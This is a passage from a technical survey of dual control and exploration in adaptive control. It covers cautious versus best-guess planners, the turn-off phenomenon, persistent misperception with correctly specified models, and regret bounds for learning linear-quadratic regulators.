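Probing outweighs caution in Case VII, although Bar-Shalom and Tse wrote that caution dominates in every case except IV. The optimal action is 0.85, two and a half times the best-guess action. Missing the target at the first step is not penalized, and only a quarter of any deviation carries over to the second, so the agent can experiment with little penalty before its accuracy matters. Even the cautious action, at 0.49, is higher than the best-guess action, because the cautious planner expects to act weakly at the second step and starts correcting the drift early. Bar-Shalom and Tse's remark does fit their own approximate algorithm, which moved the action in the wrong direction, lowering it to 0.08.

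More elaborate methods did not reliably do better. The cautious rule had a lower cost than the three-term algorithm in six of the seven cases. Two other learning algorithms, by the economists Elizabeth MacRae and Gregory Chow, also did nothing in case IV, and in case VII the plain best guess had a lower cost than all three. The approximations can err in ways that are hard to foresee. *First Order Dual Control* (Norman, 1976) reports that leaving one covariance out of the three-term algorithm raises its action in case I from 1.33 to 1.746. That is closer to the optimum, and MacRae's algorithm, which chose 1.74, had a lower cost in that case than the full three-term algorithm.

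These results support simple methods, but they favour the cautious rule more than the best guess. The best guess was worst or tied for worst in the first six cases, and its loss was 5% to 37% above the optimum across all seven. It avoided larger losses because the penalty on effort limited its actions, and because most of those actions were informative.

### When each correction matters

Norman's own experiments lasted ten steps. The agent had to keep a number near zero for nine steps and then bring it to a final target, with almost no penalty on effort. Norman compared the best-guess and cautious rules with a simplified dual rule, using 100 runs for each setting.

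With a final target of zero, the cautious rule had the lowest average cost at 9.7, compared with 10.5 for the dual rule and 17.4 for the best guess. With a target of 100, the dual rule averaged 163, the best guess 1,726 and the cautious rule 3,512. In 70 of those runs, the best-guess planner had both stronger statistical evidence about the system before the final decision and a lower cost than the cautious rule. With a target of 1,000, the cautious rule again did better than the best guess, but the dual rule's cost of 5,963 was far below both and close to the 4,947 expected for an agent with full knowledge. Probing helped more as the final target grew because a small error in the estimated strength then caused a large miss.

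In a second experiment, the state carried over fully from one step to the next and the final target was 10. The average cost was 72.1 for the best guess and 15.1 for the cautious rule. Seven of the best guess's 100 runs had costs from 58 to 3,240 and made up about 83% of its total cost. The other 93 averaged about 13. One would expect this pattern from a rule that divides by an uncertain estimate. It usually works well, so an evaluation with only a few runs could easily miss the failures.

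The dual rule did worse than the cautious rule in this setting, with an average cost of 20.5 against 15.9 over 300 runs. Norman traces some of the losses to excessive probing. In one run, the estimated strength of the action was 0.157, while the true value was 1. The dual rule probed with an action of −8.1, which would have had a small effect if the estimate had been right. Instead, the state moved to −8.4, and the total cost was 47.7, compared with 12.4 for the cautious rule. The dual rule had predicted the cost of the probe using the same poor estimate that the probe was meant to improve. Probing therefore needs caution too, at least when a bad result carries over into later steps.

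*Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement* (Bar-Shalom, 1985) sorts problems by which of the three terms dominates. In a guidance problem with six unknown parameters, an interceptor had twenty steps to reach a target. Only the final position mattered, and effort was only lightly penalized. The probing term made up about 80% of the expected cost, and the three-term algorithm improved on the best guess by about 85% over 20 runs. Probing also gave the cost curve more than one low point, because strong pushes in opposite directions can be equally informative. A planner that searches only near its best guess can miss the lowest one.

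Economists built two models of the US economy from the same data. In each, the planner chose government spending to steer output, investment and consumption over seven quarters. The caution term dominated in the small model, which had five poorly known parameters. In the larger model, which had three unknown parameters, the deterministic term dominated, and the recommended spending was very close to what the best guess alone would give. Probing was negligible in both. Whether a best guess is good enough therefore depends on how well the model's parameters are known, as well as on the system it describes.

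For problems dominated by the deterministic term, Bar-Shalom recommends best-guess planning because it takes the least computation and its results are nearly optimal. About a decade earlier, the control theorist W. M. Wonham had gone further, arguing that accounting for uncertainty usually brings only marginal gains, except where disturbances are so large that the system is useless anyway. The interceptor is a counterexample, because its initial uncertainty was large but the agent could remove most of it in time to benefit. Wonham's argument is stronger where actions reveal little. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proves for one such system that when information is weak enough, even the optimal policy gains no more than a fixed amount over a plan that ignores all observations,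 however long the task lasts.

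## How an agent's own actions can stop its learning

An agent's actions determine what data it learns from. A weak action may have an effect too small to detect in the noise, and an agent that always takes the same action learns nothing about the alternatives. In both cases, the new data barely change the agent's belief, so the planner computes almost the same action again. If this loop continues while the belief is still wrong, the result is called incomplete learning. It can happen even when the agent has the right kind of model and updates its belief correctly.

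### The turn-off phenomenon

Cautious planners are prone to this loop because they act less when they are more uncertain. Suppose the doctor's estimate of the drug's strength is again *m* = 1, and the patient needs the 10-point reduction every month. Natural variation now has a standard deviation of 10 points. The table shows how much of the doctor's uncertainty one dose removes for different values of *P*, the variance of the doctor's belief.

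| *P* | Best-guess dose | Share of *P* removed | Cautious dose | Share of *P* removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 5 | 20% |
| 9 | 10 | 90% | 1 | 8% |
| 99 | 10 | 99% | 0.1 | 1% |

Control engineers call it turn-off when a planner is so unsure of what its actions do that it hardly acts, and therefore never learns their effects.

Klenske and Hennig derive turn-off for a one-dimensional system that the agent tries to hold at zero. As the variance grows, the cautious action goes to zero and the next observation leaves the variance unchanged. They conclude that such a system will never learn or act, however far it is from its target. This is strictly true only in the limit of infinite variance. At any finite variance, the cautious action is proportional to the distance from the target, so a large enough disturbance produces an informative action and learning can resume.

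Turn-off is worse when the unknown quantity changes over time. However large *P* is, one cautious dose always reduces it by less than *m*²*y*∗²/σ², where *y*∗ is the target and σ² is the variance of the natural variation. This ceiling is 1 for the doctor in the table and would be 0.25 if the estimated strength *m* fell to 0.5. If the patient's sensitivity to the drug drifts enough to add more than this ceiling to *P* each month, the doctor becomes less certain every month and keeps lowering the dose. Ritschel accordingly considers cautious control useful when the parameters are constant or nearly so, and unsuitable for time-varying systems in general. According to the same lectures, turn-off usually occurs when the action's strength or the control signal is small.

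A constant drug doesn't remove the danger. When *P* is much larger than *m*², one month's result changes the estimate from *m* to roughly

*m*(1 + *zy*∗/σ)

where *z* is that month's natural variation, measured in standard deviations. The noise multiplies the estimate by a random factor, and repeated multiplication tends to shrink a number even when gains and losses are equally likely. For example, a rise of 50% and a fall of 50% together leave three quarters of the original value. With a target as large as the natural variation, the estimate shrinks over a long run by about a fifth per month. The dose shrinks with it, and all the later doses together supply only a finite amount of information. The doctor ends up giving almost nothing, in the belief that the drug is about as likely to raise blood pressure as to lower it. If the target is more than about one and a half times the natural variation,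 the random factor tends to enlarge the estimate instead, and the doctor starts treating the patient again.

Klenske and Hennig credit the idea to work by Aoki in 1967 and Bar-Shalom in 1981. Wittenmark's 1971 research report, *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*, was devoted to it. Engineers also met it as a practical problem. *Dual control and prevention of the turn-off phenomenon* (Mookerjee, Bar-Shalom and Molusis, 1985) compared a cautious controller with a dual one on a simplified model of helicopter vibration with constant but unknown parameters. According to Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, many approximate dual controllers start with the cautious rule and add a term to the loss that measures how good the parameter estimates will be. This term has to depend on the action, because otherwise it would add the same amount to every option.

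### A sensor that works only while the agent acts

A best-guess planner doesn't act more cautiously when it is unsure, so it avoids this form of turn-off. It stops learning when its point estimate gives it no reason to take an informative action.

*BAMDP Shaping* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a caterpillar on a weed that supplies 21 units of reward per step. Each move to or from a nearby bush subtracts 5 units. There is a 10% chance that the bush supplies 150 per step, and otherwise it supplies nothing. With future rewards discounted by 5% per step, staying on the weed forever is worth 420. Moving to the bush permanently is worth only 280 on average, so a best-guess planner stays on the weed and never learns what the bush contains. The planner has the correct probabilities, but it considers only plans that ignore what it might find. If one meal reveals the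 bush's value, trying the bush once and returning if it is empty is worth about 600 on average.

Maynard-Zhang and colleagues study a planner that loses its information gradually. The state follows *x*′ = *ax* + *bu* + *w*, where *a* lies between −1 and 1, and the agent knows all the coefficients. Only the state is hidden. The sensor reading is

*y* = *cux* + *z*

where *z* is noise. The action *u* multiplies the signal, so an action of zero returns nothing but noise. A best-guess planner uses the LQG rule, *u* = −*Lx̂*. When its estimate *x̂* is close to zero, it barely acts and so learns almost nothing about where the state actually is. If the estimate starts at exactly zero, it stays there, and the planner does no better than one that ignores the sensor altogether.

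If the estimate starts elsewhere, the outcome depends on a quantity that Maynard-Zhang and colleagues call the information strength:

*q* = *a*²*L*²*c*²*S*² / σ²

Here *S* is the variance of the state when it is not observed, and σ² is the variance of the sensor noise. Near *x̂* = 0, a best-guess action reduces the variance of the next state by about *qx̂*². As in the model of Wang and colleagues, the removed variance becomes movement in the estimate, so the next squared estimate averages about (*d*² + *q*)*x̂*², where *d* = *a* − *bL*. If *d*² + *q* is less than 1, the estimate shrinks geometrically toward zero, and so do the action and the information it provides.

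The paper measures how much a planner gains over the best sequence of actions fixed in advance. In LQG, the best-guess planner's gain always grows in proportion to task length. With the action-dependent sensor, *q* has four thresholds. The paper's formulas give values of about 0.08, 0.22, 0.89 and 3.45 for its simulated system, which has *a* = 0.8, *b* = *c* = 1, movement noise of variance 1 and equal weights on the squared state and squared action.

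| Information strength *q* | Optimal planner's gain | Best-guess planner's gain |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.08 | bounded | bounded |
| 0.22 to 0.89 | grows with the task | bounded |
| above 3.45 | grows with the task | grows with the task |

In the middle range, the sensor is worth using, but a best-guess planner soon stops using it. At *q* = 0.5, when the end of the task is far enough away, the planner's squared estimate falls on average by at least 39% per step, leaving less than 1% of it after ten such steps.

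Maynard-Zhang and colleagues prove that a better planner exists by constructing one that occasionally probes. It takes the best-guess action unless its estimate is near zero, its uncertainty is close to what it would be without a sensor, and it has not probed recently. When all three conditions hold, it adds a fixed push to that action. The push causes an immediate loss, but the reading that follows is informative and can move the estimate away from zero, so the next few best-guess actions are informative too. For a small push, both the loss and the benefit grow with the square of its size, so making the push smaller can't turn a net loss into a net gain. The probe helps overall only if *q* is large enough.

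In the simulations, each probe used a push of 0.25, and probes were at least five steps apart. Over 2,000 runs per planner at *q* = 0.5, the gain from probing grew steadily with the length of the task, while the best-guess planner's gain levelled off. At *q* = 4, both gains grew. A system with three state variables showed the same pattern, although the proofs cover only systems with one.

The theory does not settle the best-guess planner's gain between 0.89 and 3.45, and in the simulations the gain appeared only near 3.45. Repeated multiplication explains this. When *d*² + *q* exceeds 1, a few runs with very large estimates can make the average squared estimate grow even while the estimate in a typical run shrinks.

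### A wrong belief that predicts correctly

The planners described so far stop learning because they act too weakly or never try an alternative. A planner can also take large, easily measured actions, respond to every result and still keep a wrong model. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, prove this for an agent that has to learn a straight line. In each period it chooses an action *x* and observes

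*y* = α + β*x* + ε

where the intercept α and the slope β are unknown constants and ε is Gaussian noise with variance 1. The agent starts with a Gaussian belief about both numbers and updates it by Bayes' rule. Its model is correctly specified, which means that the true line is among those it considers possible.

One of their examples is a firm that chooses how much to advertise, *x*. Its payoff is its sales *y* minus *x*²/2, and it maximizes the expected payoff one period at a time. The best *x* then equals the slope β, because another unit of advertising adds β to expected sales and costs *x*. Suppose the true intercept and slope are both 10. A firm that knew this would choose *x* = 10 and, on average, sell 110 and earn 110 − 50 = 60.

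Now suppose the firm believes the intercept is 26 and the slope is 8. It chooses *x* = 8 and predicts sales of 26 + 8 × 8 = 90. Actual sales average 10 + 10 × 8 = 90, so nothing in the results contradicts the belief. The firm earns 90 − 32 = 58. According to its model, raising *x* to 10 would reduce its payoff to 56, but the payoff would actually rise to 60.

Many other beliefs fit equally well. If the firm believes the slope is 12 and the intercept is −14, it chooses *x* = 12, correctly predicts sales of 130 and again earns 58. For any slope *b* within the range of possible actions, an intercept of 10 + 10*b* − *b*² makes the prediction correct at the action the firm takes. Economists call such a combination of belief and action a Berk–Nash equilibrium, meaning that the action is best given the belief and its results agree with the belief on average.

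### Why small adjustments don't correct the slope

In practice, the firm is not certain of its belief. Noise changes its estimates, the new estimates change its action, and two different actions are enough in principle to identify a line. One might therefore expect the firm to discover its mistake eventually. Kaji and colleagues show why it generally doesn't, using the precision of the slope, *V*, which is 1 divided by the slope's variance in the current belief. After *n* periods, counting the prior as equivalent to some number of observations, the next action *x* changes the precision to

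*V*′ = *V* + [*n* / (*n* + 1)] (*x* − *x̄*)²

where *x̄* is the average of past actions. A firm that has averaged 8 for a hundred periods learns nothing new about the slope by choosing 8 again, and gains about 1 unit of precision by choosing 9. Except on an event of probability zero, the agent learns the true line exactly when *V* grows without limit. It therefore needs the squared gaps between its actions and their running average to add up to infinity.

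Call the present gap *G*. After many periods, and with the belief close to one that predicts correctly, the next observation changes the slope estimate by about *G*ε/*V*. The advertiser's action equals its slope estimate, so the action changes by the same amount, and the next gap is about

*G*′ = *G*(1 + ε/*V*)

Each surprise again multiplies the gap by a random factor. With *V* = 10, a typical surprise raises or lowers the gap by 10%, so one rise and one fall leave 99% of the original gap. A smaller gap gives less information about the slope, so the estimate changes less, and therefore the next action does too.

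The shrinking also slows as *V* grows, so it isn't obvious that the squared gaps have a finite sum. If the gap shrank slowly enough, the firm could gather enough information to slow the shrinking further and keep learning. Ruling this out is the main part of the theorem's proof.

The theorem covers many rules besides the advertiser's. Let *h*(*a*, *b*) be the action that the rule prescribes for an agent certain that the intercept is *a* and the slope is *b*. The rule must depend smoothly on the belief near certainty, and at the true parameters it must satisfy what Kaji and colleagues call transversality:

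∂*h*/∂*b* ≠ *h* ∂*h*/∂*a*

If the believed slope rises by a small amount and the intercept falls by *h* times as much, the predicted outcome at the current action stays the same, so data from that action can't distinguish the old belief from the new one. Transversality requires that this change in belief still change the action. The advertiser's rule is *h* = *b*, so the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. For almost every true line at which a rule meets both conditions, the slope estimate converges to a wrong value with probability one. The same is true of lines for which the rule eventually stays at a limit, such as a spending cap.

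In the paper's simulation, 2,000 advertising firms, each with a true intercept and slope of 10, started from the same prior, whose mean was correct, and differed only in the noise they encountered. After 5,000 periods, their slope estimates had almost stopped changing. In 56% of the runs, the firm overestimated its intercept and so gave advertising too little credit for its sales. In the other 44%, it made the opposite mistake. Earlier economic models of overconfidence assumed that people hold a fixed mistaken belief about their own ability, whereas in this simulation the mistake arises from ordinary learning.

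An estimate that is wrong with probability one may still be close to the truth. The firm's final belief about the slope is a normal distribution with some width, which gives zero probability to the estimate being exactly right. The theorem doesn't show how large the error is. If the precision stops growing at 10, the standard deviation of the slope is about 0.32, and the advertiser's expected loss is only 0.05 per period. If it stops at 0.5, the expected loss is 1 per period. Even before it starts, the firm is certain that it will never learn the exact slope.

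### A rule that keeps learning

The theorem doesn't apply to a planner that aims for a fixed outcome. Suppose the firm wanted average sales of exactly 90 and didn't care about the cost of advertising. It would choose *x* = 8 under both the wrong belief of 26 and 8 and the true values of 10 and 10. Changes in the belief that don't alter its fit to the data no longer affect the action, so transversality fails.

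Without transversality, the gap no longer shrinks by multiplication. The action still responds to the average of past noise, which typically falls in proportion to 1/√*n*. The squared gaps therefore fall roughly as 1/*n*, and their sum grows without limit. Kaji and colleagues prove that the agent learns the line completely with probability close to one when the target is zero and the prior is concentrated near a true intercept of 0 and a true slope of 1.

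Such learning can be extremely slow. By the same approximation, the precision in this case grows with the logarithm of time, reaching about 7 after a thousand periods and 14 after a million. Between those two points, the standard deviation of the slope would fall only from about 0.38 to 0.27. Under the rule that is sure to find the slope eventually, finding it also adds little, because any belief that predicts correctly at the current action already gives the right action.

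A small change in the objective brings the failure back. Kaji and colleagues consider a central bank that wants inflation on target but also incurs a penalty for using its policy instrument. However small the penalty, transversality holds unless inflation would be on target without any intervention. A cautious bank and a best-guess bank follow the same rule in the limit of certainty, and neither learns the true effect of its policy, so the failure has little to do with caution. The theorem also applies to automated bidding or pricing, including by AI agents that a firm instructs to maximize each period's payoff.

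### Stopping short can be optimal

An agent following any of these rules looks only one period ahead. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) studies the optimal policy for an agent that discounts each further period by a factor δ. This agent is a dual planner, and it experiments whenever the information is worth the payoff it gives up. For every δ below one, and for almost every true line in the advertising, pricing and inflation examples, it still ends with a wrong slope with probability one.

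Once the belief is fairly concentrated, moving the action a small distance from the apparent optimum reduces immediate reward in proportion to the square of that distance. The value of the extra information is also of second order, and for a discounting agent it eventually becomes too small to justify the variation in actions that complete learning needs. The optimal policy can jump between actions, so the theorem for smooth rules doesn't apply to it directly. The proof shows that, near certainty, the policy stays close enough to a smooth rule for the gap to shrink in the same way.

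So any policy with a positive chance of learning such a line completely is suboptimal for every δ below one. An agent that has settled on a wrong model therefore hasn't necessarily explored too little. To tell whether it has, an observer also needs to know what the agent would have had to give up to get the missing information and how much it could still have gained from it. In the examples of the caterpillar and the action-dependent sensor, the best-guess planner does lose by failing to learn, because the information it passes up is worth more than what it would have had to give up.

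The simulations in Part II show how a wrong belief can survive optimal experimentation. In one advertising case, the true intercept and slope were both 1, and the firm initially estimated the slope at 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. After 1,000 periods, the median estimate over 256 runs was 0.53. A firm with that estimate would earn about 1.39 per period, when it could earn 1.5. When the starting estimate was 1.5, the median ended at 1.36. These firms were very impatient, with δ = 0.6, so a payoff ten periods away counted for less than 1% of an immediate one. The theorem also covers far more patient firms, but it doesn't quantify how close their estimates would come to the truth.

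The result changes if the agent is infinitely patient, meaning that it cares only about its average payoff over an endless future. Such an agent can experiment forever without lowering that average, provided that its experiments become rare or small enough. Many researchers in reinforcement learning judge a method by its regret, which here means the total payoff lost compared with an agent that knows the truth. A method whose regret grows more slowly than time achieves the best possible long-run average. Kaji and colleagues point out that such a method may still be a poor choice for an agent that discounts the future, because that agent also cares about when the losses from experimenting occur.

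Economists have known for decades that optimal learners may stop too early to find the truth. Rothschild (1974) showed that a seller who experiments optimally with prices can settle permanently on the wrong one, and Kiefer and Nyarko (1989) studied the optimal control of an unknown straight line. Lai and Robbins (1982) are forerunners in statistics, where researchers usually judge a learning rule by whether it converges or by its cumulative loss. Kaji and colleagues go further, claiming that failure is the norm for a standard Gaussian regression.

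That claim assumes that the line never changes, today's action doesn't affect tomorrow's conditions, no competitor responds, and the agent's only data come from its own actions. Kaji and colleagues acknowledge that outside data, compulsory experiments or natural variation could change the conclusion. If delivery errors moved the firm's advertising up or down by one unit every period, and the firm could see the amounts, the precision of its slope estimate would grow in proportion to time. The firm could also produce this variation itself by adding random noise to its decisions, at some cost every period.

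## How much random exploration repairs

Researchers have studied the costs and benefits of adding random noise to an agent's actions most closely in the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a version of the LQG problem in which the agent sees the whole state. The state follows

*x*′ = *Ax* + *Bu* + *w*

where *x* and *u* can each be a list of numbers, the matrices *A* and *B* describe the system, and *w* is noise. Each step costs a quadratic penalty on the state and the action. The agent knows the penalties but not *A* or *B*.

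Regret here is the agent's total cost over *T* steps minus *T* times the lowest average cost per step it could achieve if it knew *A* and *B*.

### Errors that feedback hides

For a system with one state variable, *a* = *b* = 1, noise of variance 1 and a loss of *x*² + *u*² at each step, the best rule is *u* = −0.618*x*. Its average loss is 1.618 per step.

Suppose the agent believes that *a* = 1.771 and *b* = 2. The best rule for that model is *u* = −0.771*x*, and the model predicts that each state will be 1.771 − 2 × 0.771 = 0.229 times the one before, plus noise. In the real system the factor is 1 − 0.771, which is also 0.229. The agent's predictions are therefore correct on average, although it believes its action is twice as strong as it is. It also correctly predicts its average cost, 1.683. That cost is 4% above the optimum, so regret grows by about 0.065 per step.

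While an agent follows a fixed rule *u* = −*Lx*, it can estimate only the combination *a* − *bL* from its data, which is another case of incomplete learning. If it adds a random number η to each action, the next state also contains *b*η. Since the agent knows η, it can estimate *b* separately.

### The price of the noise

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, calculate how much noise a best-guess planner should add. Their starting point is the cost of a wrong model. In one dimension, using *L̂* instead of the best *L* raises the average cost by

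(*r* + *b*²*p*) (*L̂* − *L*)² *S*

where *S* is the variance of the state under the rule *L̂*, and *r* and *p* are the effort penalty and cost-to-go coefficient from the LQG calculation. A small model error ε changes *L̂* roughly in proportion to ε, so the excess cost is proportional to ε². In the example, an agent that knows *a* but believes *b* is 1.1 pays 0.14% more than the optimum. If it believes *b* is 1.2, it pays 0.54% more, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. Mania and colleagues prove the quadratic relation for systems of any size, as long as the error is small enough.

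Now let the exploration noise have variance σ². Over *T* steps, the noise itself costs about *T*σ², leaving out constants. It also reduces the squared error in the hidden direction to about 1/(*T*σ²), and an error of that size costs about 1/σ² over *T* steps. Together,

regret ≈ 1/σ² + *T*σ²

The sum is smallest at σ² = 1/√*T*, where both terms equal √*T*. For a task of 10,000 steps, the best variance is 0.01 and the sum is 200. If the variance is ten times as large, or a tenth as large, the sum is 1,010.

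An agent that doesn't know *T* can let the variance of its noise shrink as *t* to the power −1/2, where *t* is the number of steps so far. Over the whole task, the noise then adds about 2√*T* to regret. The squared error at step *t* is about 1/(2√*t*), which adds up to another √*T*, so regret is still of order √*T*.

A planner that guards against model error has a worse regret guarantee. *Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2018) presented the first provably computationally efficient algorithm with regret that grows more slowly than *T*. Its controller had to work for every model within the estimated error, and the bound on its excess cost was proportional to ε rather than ε². Choosing σ to minimize √*T*/σ + *T*σ² then gives a regret bound of order *T*^(2/3).

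This comparison favours the best guess only once the model is good. Mania and colleagues point out that the error must be much smaller before theory guarantees stability under best-guess control, and they consider robustness important when uncertainty is moderate. No single error tolerance works for every system. For example, if *a* = 1 and *b* is tiny, an agent that estimates *b* as zero cannot find a rule that stabilizes its model.

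### Why cleverer exploration doesn't grow more slowly

Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, prove a lower bound on regret when *A* and *B* are both unknown. For every algorithm and almost any system, there is a similar system on which the algorithm's regret is at least of order √*T*. This rules out regret that grows only with the logarithm of *T*, which quadratic costs like these often allow and which some researchers had conjectured was possible here.

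Their proof uses models that look alike under optimal feedback. Increasing the strength from *b* to *b* + Δ and *a* by *L*Δ leaves *a* − *bL* unchanged, so an agent that follows the optimal rule for one of these systems can't tell which it is controlling. The two systems have different optimal rules, and the agent has to deviate from the rule it is following to tell them apart.

Let *D* be the sum of the squared deviations over the whole task. The deviations add about *D* to the loss and reduce the squared error in the estimate of Δ to roughly 1/*D*. The remaining error adds about *T*/*D* over *T* steps. The total, *D* + *T*/*D*, is at least 2√*T* for any *D*. This rough calculation applies to planned experiments as well as to random noise, so better planning can't change the growth rate.

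Simchowitz and Foster also show that best-guess control with added noise achieves the best possible dependence on the size of the system. With *d*ₓ state variables and *d*ᵤ inputs, regret grows as √(*d*ᵤ²*d*ₓ*T*), up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of inputs doubles regret, while doubling the number of state variables raises it by about 41%. The added noise is needed only for the *d*ₓ*d*ᵤ directions that can't be learned under feedback alone. The system's own noise is enough to learn the rest, with regret that grows only with log *T*.

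"Naive exploration is optimal" is therefore a claim about how fast regret grows in the worst case. It doesn't mean that a random push is the best action at any particular step, as a dual planner's action would be. Constants can also matter more than the growth rate. *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (Ziemann and Sandberg, 2022) reports that, in many reasonable classes of systems, system properties hidden in these constants can affect regret exponentially.

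The result also doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning in general. Simchowitz and Foster note that when states and actions are discrete, exploring with occasional random actions can take exponentially more time as tasks get longer. If an agent must make twenty correct choices in a row to reach a reward, with two options each time, choosing at random will succeed about once in a million attempts. In LQR, by contrast, every small random change to the input provides some information about *B*.

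### When the agent can stop exploring

The lower bound depends on model errors that change the best action but can't be detected under optimal feedback. *Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) calls a system "controller identifiable" if it has no such errors, and studies agents that already know a model close to the truth. Their regret can stay bounded if none of the remaining unknowns affects the optimal rule to first order. If some do, regret grows as log *T* when all of those unknowns can be detected under optimal feedback, and as √*T* when at least one can't.

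Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, express the condition in terms of cost and extend it to problems where some or all actions add nothing to the cost. An error is invisible if it doesn't change the distribution of the data under the optimal rule, and harmless if planning with it doesn't raise the cost to second order. Controller identifiability means that every invisible error is harmless.

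They illustrate this with the one-dimensional system, where *a* and *b* are unknown and nonzero. With a penalty on the action, the condition fails. In the numerical example, raising the believed *b* by a small Δ and the believed *a* by 0.618Δ leaves the data unchanged under the optimal rule but raises the recommended *L* by about 0.24Δ.

Without the penalty, the best rule cancels the state, so *L* = *a*/*b*. The invisible errors now multiply *a* and *b* by the same factor, so *L* doesn't change. An agent that believes *a* = *b* = 2 when both are 1 still chooses *u* = −*x*, the best action. It only has to know which action brings the state to zero. An agent penalized for effort also has to know how much a little more effort would achieve, which depends on *b* itself. The firm with a fixed sales target and free advertising could likewise act correctly on a wrong model.

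Prior knowledge can have the same effect as removing the penalty. An agent that knows *b* can work out *a* from *a* − *bL*, so optimal feedback leaves no parameter unknown. Liu proves that, with a penalty on every input and an invertible matrix *A*, the condition holds only if feedback reveals every unknown parameter.

Vignola and colleagues prove that, when the condition holds, a best-guess planner's expected regret grows no faster than log²*T*, even if it stops adding noise after an initial exploration phase. Their algorithm explores for a number of steps proportional to log *T* by adding noise to a safe starting controller. It then acts on its best estimate, which it updates at intervals. If the estimated model has no stabilizing rule, or the recommended feedback or the state becomes too large, the algorithm returns permanently to the starting controller. This can add regret proportional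 to *T*, so the exploration phase must be long enough to keep the probability of such a failure at or below 1/*T*².

The table compares the growth rates without their constants.

| Steps | *T*^(2/3) | √*T* | log²*T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 464 | 100 | 85 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1,000 | 191 |
| 100 million | 215,000 | 10,000 | 339 |

Free actions alone don't guarantee the slower growth. Vignola and colleagues describe a system with two state variables in which the action moves the second directly and the first by an unknown factor θ. If θ is zero, the best policy is to do nothing, which reveals nothing about θ. If θ is slightly positive or slightly negative, the best policies are small actions in opposite directions. Every system with a nonzero θ satisfies the condition, but the constant in the log² guarantee grows without limit as θ approaches zero. Over the whole family, worst-case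 regret is at least of order √*T*. However, the proved minimum with free actions is 0.00036√*T* − 2.4, which is positive only after about 44 million steps.

An agent generally can't check the condition in advance, because it depends on the unknown system, but sometimes basic physics is enough to establish it. In a simulation, Vignola and colleagues had an agent balance a pole on a cart, with no penalty on its actions and a motor of unknown strength. The pole's length determines the ratio between a push's effect on the cart and its effect on the pole. An agent that knew this ratio had regret consistent with the log² bound over 700,000 steps, while the regret of an agent that had to estimate the two effects separately grew visibly faster.

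### Randomness only while data are scarce

The shrinking-noise schedule depends on elapsed time, whereas Rantzer's minimax controllers stop randomizing once they have enough data. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (Rantzer, 2025) derives an exact solution for a system where the agent can push every state variable directly but doesn't know whether a push moves it up or down. Without input, the state also turns in an unknown way and grows by a known factor α at each step.

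At each step, the controller computes *y*, a measure of the evidence for its best-fitting model. If *y* is at least the threshold 2α²|*x*|², the controller acts as if the model were true. Otherwise, it chooses a random action with the same average squared size as a full correction, but with a mean equal to the best-guess action multiplied by *y*/(2α²|*x*|²). With one state variable and *y* at half the threshold, it could apply the full correction in the more likely direction with probability 75% and in the opposite direction with probability 25%. With no evidence, it would choose the direction by a coin flip, whereas a planner that used the average of the two possible strengths would do nothing.

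The threshold rises with the square of the state, so the same evidence can be enough for a small correction but not for a large one. In simulations with 10 and 100 state variables, the controller brought the state under control after almost exactly 10 and 100 steps respectively, once it had enough data to estimate every direction.

Rantzer measures success by the worst-case ratio of the total squared state to the total squared disturbance. The smallest ratio any controller can guarantee is (α + √(1 + α²))². For α = 1 this is about 5.8, compared with 1 for an agent that knows the system and can cancel the state completely. This guarantee holds for any disturbances, but it doesn't imply that the average cost approaches the optimum, as a regret bound would.

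The 2026 single-input solution allows a penalty on the input and uncertainty about both the strength and the direction of the action's effect. In Rantzer's simulation of an unstable system, the controller did nothing for three steps because the state was in a region where exploring wasn't worthwhile. It then randomized its action for one step and quickly learned the parameters.

An agent can also explore without random noise. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (Bartos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a bonus, known in reinforcement learning as an intrinsic reward, from the cost of states and actions about which past data provide little information. The bonus is large enough that, with high probability, the modified cost of a rule is no higher than its true cost. This makes the agent optimistic, so it tries uncertain actions until it has enough data to tell that they are worse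 than it estimated. The bonus shrinks as data accumulate, and regret is again of order √*T*, up to logarithmic factors.

Subtracting the bonus usually leaves another LQR problem, which standard methods solve quickly. Bartos and colleagues compared five algorithms on two tasks, controlling an aircraft's pitch and controlling a drone, with 40 noise sequences of 200 steps each. Their own algorithm had modestly lower median regret than the others in both tasks, and it updated its controller about ten times faster than the other two optimistic methods. The theoretical size of the bonus depends on quantities an agent wouldn't know, so they tuned the size on simulated data.

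### Nonlinear systems and wrong model families

Some of these results extend to nonlinear systems. In *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) study an agent that knows the form of the dynamics but not the parameters, and that learns over many separate episodes. If the optimal policy produces data that identify every parameter, regret grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of episodes. Otherwise, their bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes. Requiring the data to identify every parameter is stricter than controller identifiability, because it includes parameters the agent could get wrong without harm. Vignola and colleagues leave open whether this requirement can be relaxed.

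The nonlinear results assume smooth dynamics and an initial policy that can identify the parameters, even if slowly. They also assume that every policy the agent might try has a bounded expected cost. According to Wang, Lee and colleagues, this bound lets the algorithm occasionally use a bad policy without losing too much.

Exploration can't correct a model family that doesn't contain the true system. *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (Lee, Rantzer and Matni, 2024) analyzes an agent that combines a fixed set of basis matrices that only approximately describe the dynamics. The regret bound has the usual √*T* or log²*T* term plus a term proportional to *T*, because even the best combination leaves an error that adds regret at every step.

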